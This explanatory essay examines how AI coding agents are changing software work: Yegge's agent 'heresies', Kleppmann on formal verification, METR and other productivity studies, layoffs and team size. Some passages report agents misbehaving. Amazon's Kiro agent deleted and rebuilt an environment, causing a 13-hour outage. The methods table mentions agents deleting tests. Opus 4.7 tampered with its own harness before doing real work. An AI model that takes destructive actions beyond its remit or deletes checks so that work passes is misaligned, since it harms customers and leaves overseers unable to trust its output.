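Yegge told The Pragmatic Engineer they would, and explained how heresies like those in Gas Town arise. A wrong idea about the design spreads among the agents, in code that nobody reads. The product starts to fail in small ways for no clear reason. When Yegge has agents investigate, he may learn that the program has two complete databases, both in use, and picks between them at random. He has the agents remove the mistake, but one document still mentions it. An agent later reads that document, decides the idea makes sense, and builds it again.

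His remedy is to describe the heresy at the start of the agents' instructions, as a known mistake on this project, and to repeat the warning from time to time. He may also add software that blocks the mistake. This only works for a heresy that someone has already found, and by then it has done some damage. Tests could help find one sooner. If the program chose evenly between two databases, a test that saves a customer's address and reads it back would fail about half the time, though a hurried programmer might rerun it, see it pass and move on.

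Yegge was reluctant to add too many such fixes. His agents kept submitting pull requests, as outside contributors do, but he wanted them to put their changes straight into the project. He could have added workarounds, but he expected Opus 5 to understand the instruction. He was following *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, which he took to mean that making models bigger works better than trying to teach them what people know. But in a passage that Willison quotes from August 2026, Yegge says Gas Town worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 and "fell apart at the seams" with 4.7, which always tried to fiddle with Gas Town itself before doing any real work. A newer model can fix old mistakes and introduce new ones, so a team that relies on instructions has to recheck them with each model.

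### Kleppmann's proofs

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Formal verification means proving that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. When Orosz (2026) discussed this with him in April, in *Designing Data-Intensive Applications with Martin Kleppmann*, Kleppmann gave the example of a function that joins two lists. The joined list should be as long as the two originals combined. A test might check this when the second list has zero, one or five items. A proof can cover every length by induction, showing that the property holds when the second list is empty, and that if it holds for a second list of any given length, it also holds when that list has one more item.

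Joining lists is simple enough to check by reading. Kleppmann's own research involves harder cases, such as shared documents with no central server. One person may edit a document just as another takes away their permission to edit. Some devices receive the edit first and accept it, while others receive the permission change first and reject the edit, so the copies differ permanently. Programmers can't test every order of events, and Kleppmann thinks a proof is worth the work when a mistake would corrupt data or open a security hole.

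Formal verification, which means proving that code is correct, used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof. Kleppmann never used formal verification when he worked in industry because it took too long.

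Kleppmann thinks LLMs make verification both easier and more necessary, because they are getting better at writing proofs and they produce more code than people can review. It hardly matters if an LLM invents a false step, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the LLM has to try again. In December 2025 a specialist still had to guide the process, but Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. Willison (2025) agreed that LLM-written code could benefit enormously from stronger verification. He cited research from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown promising results in three verification languages.

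Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty then moves to writing the specification. His list example shows how easily a specification can fall short, since a function that ignores the contents of both lists and returns the right number of zeros still satisfies the rule about length. A good specification would also define which items the new list contains and their order. He thinks writing one is still much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI could help translate it into ordinary language for people to check.

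He looks forward to a time when nobody needs to read AI-generated code, just as few people now read what a compiler produces. Beck and Fowler would have reason to hesitate, because they think people discover what they want partly by working on the code. If they are right, someone who skips that work will also find it harder to write the specification. Orosz later devoted an episode of The Pragmatic Engineer to the prediction, asking Hillel Wayne, a consultant and teacher of formal methods, whether it would come true.

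### What each method can catch

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Faults in the cases someone thought to test | Other cases, mistakes the test shares with the code, and anything covered by a test the agent has deleted |
| Tolerances | No particular fault, but they limit the harm from many, including unexpected ones | Harm greater than the margin, and attackers who look for the weakest point |
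| Instructions | Mistakes that someone has already noticed and described | New mistakes, and known ones when the agent ignores the warning |
| Proofs | Any way in which the code departs from its specification | Mistakes in the specification, and anything it leaves out |

Suppose an agent tidies the shop's delivery code and changes "£50 or more" to "more than £50". The tests for £20 and £60 baskets still pass. A proof would fail if the specification gave the rule correctly. An instruction would help only if someone had seen this mistake before and written it down. If the shop released the change to a few customers first, it would overcharge fewer people, but it might not notice until someone with a basket of exactly £50 complained.

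Now suppose a customer has a £55 basket and a £10 voucher. The shop's owner may want to charge for delivery, because the customer is paying only £45, or may not have thought about it. The agent will pick one answer, and its tests and even its proof may match that choice, so the programmer still has to ask the owner.

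## Jobs, teams and working hours

### The guests' estimates

In an interview recorded in January 2026 and released in March, Yegge said he was writing ten times more code than ever before, and having fun. His better-known figure, a hundred times, began as a hypothetical when he asked The Pragmatic Engineer's listeners to suppose, "for sake of argument", that an engineer became a hundred times as productive, to discuss who would benefit. Within a few minutes he was using the number as a fact, and Orosz repeated it without the qualification when he introduced the episode.

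Orosz said that Peter Steinberger, working alone, produces what once took a team of ten good engineers. Boris Cherny had told him about building 20 working prototypes of one Claude Code feature in two days. Orosz thought this would once have taken two weeks, and that most people would have stopped at three prototypes. Cherny presumably threw most of the 20 away, so the number is better evidence of how quickly prototypes can now be built than of how much more useful work he did.

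Orosz had noticed large gains in his own work too. But when he asked for production software that showed such gains, Yegge named none. He said that large companies fail to absorb what their fastest engineers produce, and that those engineers get blocked and quit. He called these firms "the big dead companies" and said that people didn't know it yet. He expected the gains that did come through to appear first in quarterly earnings, where nobody would recognise them.

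His explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since outsiders can't tell a hidden gain from no gain. At the Utah gathering in February, Yegge, Beck and the productivity researcher Laura Tacho wrote a joint statement, published by Orosz, doubting that any technology would improve an organisation's performance unless the organisation first dealt with its human and systems-level problems. If they are right, a company whose engineers write code a hundred times faster may get little more software out of it.

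### Outside measurements

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, but as Willison reported, they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. Orosz covered the trial in his newsletter, in *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, and pointed out that these developers worked on large codebases.

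METR (2026) tried again from August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both results were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. METR thinks the results probably understate the time saved, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had kept tasks out of the study in case they had to do them by hand. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to count their hours.

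METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data could not show by how much. The slowdown measured in 2025 therefore no longer describes the tools. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because nearly every figure the podcast's guests give is an estimate of their own work.

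METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and value. The two can differ, as when a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that this had raised the quantity more than the value. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

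Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate what this did for a researcher's total output:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is total output, C is code, N is everything else the researcher does, and β is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If β is one half, N stays the same and C rises eightfold, Y rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. By the same formula, a hundredfold rise in code would make a researcher ten times as productive. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5 rather than 2.8, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also takes more lines to do the same job, the gain could be about twofold. Some of Kwa's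 colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those times, and the result is best read as an upper limit.

The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that the share of research tasks its agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for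 users.

A success rate allows only a rough estimate of productivity. If the 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks that the agents succeeded at took people no time, and the rest took as long as before, researchers would finish these tasks about 1.9 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would reduce that gain, and partial help on the other tasks would increase it. The 1.9 figure is close to Kwa's estimate and the survey's. A two- or threefold gain would be extraordinary in most professions, but it is far from tenfold. At OpenAI, the gain has been rising fast.

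### Whether agents slow teams down

*Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) gives examples of problems the extra code can cause. For a while, anyone who began typing on Claude's website before the page finished loading lost the first few words. The fault affected every paying customer, and Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80% of the code, fixed it only after Orosz complained in public. At Amazon, engineers let the company's Kiro agent change a cost calculator for cloud customers. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

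Orosz blamed the engineers who had given the agent too much freedom. He also thought Anthropic's haste made business sense. The company had built Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in ten days, while Microsoft needed two or three months to respond. But Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, warned his team that agents lowered the standard of its releases, discouraged refactoring and did not speed up its work. The chief technology officer of Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, thought LLMs made projects easier to start but left bloated code that slowed them down later.

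These are selected cases, and software had outages before AI agents. In February, Orosz reported broader data that Tacho had from DX, a company that measures developers' productivity. Some organisations had twice as many incidents that affected customers, and others had half as many. She thought AI magnified whatever was already there, so healthy organisations improved and dysfunctional ones became "dysfunctional faster". Developers in her data reported saving about four hours a week.

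Companies can easily miss this if they count the wrong thing. Uber found that its heaviest AI users submitted 52% more pull requests than other engineers, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, saw this as a change in productivity unlike any he had seen before. The count doesn't show whether the code was good, or whether those engineers were already the busiest. When judging performance, Meta managers now consider how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) each engineer uses. Yegge recommends the same measure because he thinks it shows that people are trying and learning. Once token use affects someone's job, though, a high count may only show that they are trying to raise it.

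### Layoffs

Yegge told The Pragmatic Engineer that large companies would lose about half their engineers. He argued that engineers were starting to use tokens that cost as much as their salaries, so a company with a fixed budget could afford AI for only half of them. He added that half didn't want to prompt anyway and were ready to quit.

Suppose 100 engineers cost $20 million a year, and AI for each engineer costs as much as the engineer does. The same $20 million then pays for 50 engineers with AI. If AI doubles what each engineer produces, the company gets the same output as before. With Kwa's figure of 2.5 times, output rises by 25%. The argument therefore holds only if both the AI bill and the productivity gain are large, and even then a company might prefer to raise the budget and keep everyone.

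OpenAI's heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But these were extreme cases, at a company that makes the models its researchers use.

Yegge's time at Google gave him another reason to expect cuts. He thinks employees there became territorial and began to fight over the remaining work once the company had more people than work. If AI lets everyone do far more, a company must find more work or get rid of people.

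In the same conversation he insisted that AI is "not a replacement function" and exists to make engineers better at their jobs. Both claims can be true, since AI could help the engineers who stay while its cost leads employers to cut others. Yegge was angry with Amazon for laying off 16,000 people and blaming AI when, in his view, it had no AI strategy. He hoped that groups of two to 20 people would take up some of the work, but he didn't know whether this would mean a huge number of new companies or people leaving software altogether.

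The cuts known from early 2026 were well short of half, but Yegge gave no date, so he could still be right. Orosz wrote in March that Meta was reportedly preparing to lay off up to 20% of its staff. Khosrowshahi could imagine Uber no longer adding engineers, perhaps in five years. One traditional company with more than 10,000 developers was hiring aggressively for a team that built AI tools, so that it could stop outsourcing. Fowler pointed out in February that the industry had been shrinking since the end of near-zero interest rates, which makes it hard to tell how many of the job cuts AI has caused.

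### Booch and Beck on earlier scares

Booch thinks engineers have been through changes like AI before. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*, he divides the field's history by what engineers mainly worked on: algorithms from the 1940s to the 1970s, then objects (which bundle data with the code that uses it) until the 2000s, and since then whole systems assembled from libraries and platforms that other people wrote. When compilers arrived, programmers feared becoming obsolete, but the profession moved on to harder problems. He considers AI another such step: "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not."

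Booch also responded to Dario Amodei's forecast, which one headline reported as AI possibly replacing software engineers in six to 12 months. He said systems thinking, human judgment and responsibility would remain central to the work. Amodei's timing looks wrong. The episode came out in February 2026, so the 12 months are nearly over, and OpenAI's agents still fail at three-quarters of the serving code they attempt.

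Booch may still be wrong about the longer term. A compiler translates decisions that a programmer has already made, while an agent makes many of the decisions itself. He also argued that current tools mostly repeat patterns from problems they have seen many times, but that argument has become less convincing as the tools finish longer research tasks. He did not expect every job to survive. He called the software delivery pipeline, the steps that take finished code to users, "low hanging fruit" for automation, and said the people who run it would need new skills.

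Beck traced the wish to do without programmers back to Cobol, a language meant to let business analysts write their own programs. He told Orosz at the February summit that the idea had returned repeatedly since the 1970s, and that programmers should ask why people kept wanting to get rid of them. This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. But every earlier attempt still needed someone to write precise instructions, whereas agents can work from vague ones.

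### Juniors, seniors and the middle

At the summit Beck called this "the golden age of the junior programmer". Parents had told him that their children were thinking of leaving computer science, and he compared this to giving up carpentry because someone had invented the circular saw. He had explained his reasoning in December 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. A junior who once needed three hours to work out which programming interface to use can now spend 20 minutes comparing the options an AI suggests. Beck advised managers that hiring juniors had become a better bet, provided the juniors spent the saved time learning and didn't simply accept what the AI wrote.

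Heinemeier Hansson thinks AI favours senior engineers. Amazon's response to its outages fits that view, since it now requires a more senior colleague to approve any change that junior and mid-level engineers make with AI. Beck's point is about how fast juniors learn, while Amazon was worried about what they might break now. An employer could accept both points and still hire only seniors, because a junior may leave before the employer benefits from what they have learned.

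Yegge wrote an essay called "Death of the Junior Developer", but by 2026 he was more worried about excellent engineers who still checked every line, a concern about habits more than rank.

Engineers in the middle may have the most to fear from AI. Orosz heard engineering leaders say privately that it was leaving mid-career staff behind, because new graduates used the tools better and seniors had more experience. Beck worried about a different middle group, the people who had taken up programming for the money. He said many of them went into real estate after the dotcom crash. This group is much larger now, and he didn't know where it would go.

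### Teams

Beck's main worry about teams was the "re-soloing" of programming. Extreme Programming had got people who were not naturally sociable to talk to each other for hours a day, and he thought the results were very good. When programmers with six agents said they were managing a team, he told them they were using six tools. Yegge had said nearly the opposite a few weeks earlier, when he compared 80 agents to 80 engineers. For Beck, the difference is that a colleague sees the problem differently or has more energy that day. Five people with ten agents each may produce as much as 50 people did, but they no longer have to talk to each other.

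Thomas Dohmke, a former chief executive of GitHub, spoke at the same summit and was more cheerful about it. He said that remote work is lonely and that agents gave him sparring partners. People at the startups Yegge knows have to communicate more. One team shouted at a colleague for building a feature the team had requested two hours earlier, because too much had changed.

Fowler asked whether "two-pizza teams", groups small enough to share two pizzas, would become one-pizza teams, "because agents don't eat pizza". He bet that they would stay the same size and get much more done. After both events Orosz called smaller teams "a certainty", because about 20 engineering leaders had told him that theirs were shrinking. At one leader's 200-year-old agricultural company, teams of six to ten were slowly shrinking to three or four. But Rajeev Rajan, Atlassian's chief technology officer, said that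 AI-native teams there weren't necessarily smaller, and sometimes produced two to five times as much. His account supports Fowler's bet, and reports from about 20 people weren't enough to call smaller teams a certainty.

Fowler also doubted that one person with many agents was the best arrangement. Two people might control one agent better, and they would still have each other to talk to. Beck had tried this and liked it, partly because AI was slow. If an agent takes three minutes, a pair can discuss how they name things or what to do next, but 15 seconds is too short for that. Faster models will shorten the waits on small tasks, but agents now take on work that lasts for hours, which leaves plenty of time to talk if the pair don't each start another agent.

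### Working hours

Yegge described a "vampiric effect" in which AI excites people, they work too hard, and it drains them. He was napping during the day, and so were friends at startups. He theorized that agents take the easy parts of the job, so an engineer who once moved between hard thinking and routine typing now does hard thinking all the time. He said an employer "might only get three productive hours" a day out of someone working at full speed, and should accept that or risk breaking the company.

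He offered no measurements for this, and his conclusion depends on how much AI helps. If three hours with AI produced a hundred times a normal day's work, no sensible employer would object to a short day. If AI multiplies hourly output by 2.5, three hours with it produce as much as seven and a half without it, which is roughly a normal working day. The engineer could go home early and the employer would lose almost nothing, but there would be no large surplus to share.

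Yegge wanted to know who gets that surplus. The company gets all of it if an engineer works eight hours at a hundred times the old rate, while an engineer who works ten minutes and tells nobody keeps it all. He thought neither was good, and that engineers must learn to say no, because companies give people more work until they break. Orosz objected that it's different for early employees with a meaningful share of the company, though he agreed that they are a minority. Steinberger owns his project and so keeps what he gains, but Orosz noted that he doesn't sleep much either, so ownership may make the arrangement fairer without making it less tiring.

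Saying no is also harder than Yegge made it sound. Orosz recalled AI startups where people worked from nine to nine, six days a week, and posted from the office at three in the morning. An engineer at Meta who cuts back on agents will have a lower token count at the next review. Yegge liked Dario Amodei's suggestion of paying staff for the value they created even after they leave.

According to Orosz's summary, Fowler advised people at the summit to notice when they start producing "negative value" and take a break. They can do this without an employer's agreement. For instance, a tired engineer who approves a bad change at eight in the evening may spend the next morning repairing it, and would have achieved more by stopping at seven.

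### Grief and new jobs

Yegge had also grieved, most intensely for six or seven days, with milder months before and after. During those days he went through the abilities that had made him feel special, such as memorising and computing, and checked off the ones that no longer mattered. He said the world went monochrome. Then he noticed that he was writing a lot of code and enjoying it. Orosz, who had written about his own sense of loss in January, returned to the subject in his closing comments on The Pragmatic Engineer. He thought many engineers were quietly going through something similar, and that it usually took them longer than a week.

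Orosz also returned to Yegge's comparison with computer graphics. In 1992 Yegge's university course taught him to calculate which pixel came next on a line. Two years later the same course taught animation, and over time the jobs moved from writing device drivers to building game worlds. Orosz suggested that engineers spend less time asking whether they will have jobs and more time asking what the new jobs will look like. The comparison is encouraging partly because people kept wanting more and better games, and Yegge is sure that demand for software will never shrink either.

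Millions of people who can't program may soon be making their own software, and Orosz and Yegge discussed what work this might create. Orosz thought these people would need dependable services to build on, which someone would have to keep up to date as regulations changed. Yegge suggested an agent that knows a person well and can search the software others have made for something that person would like.
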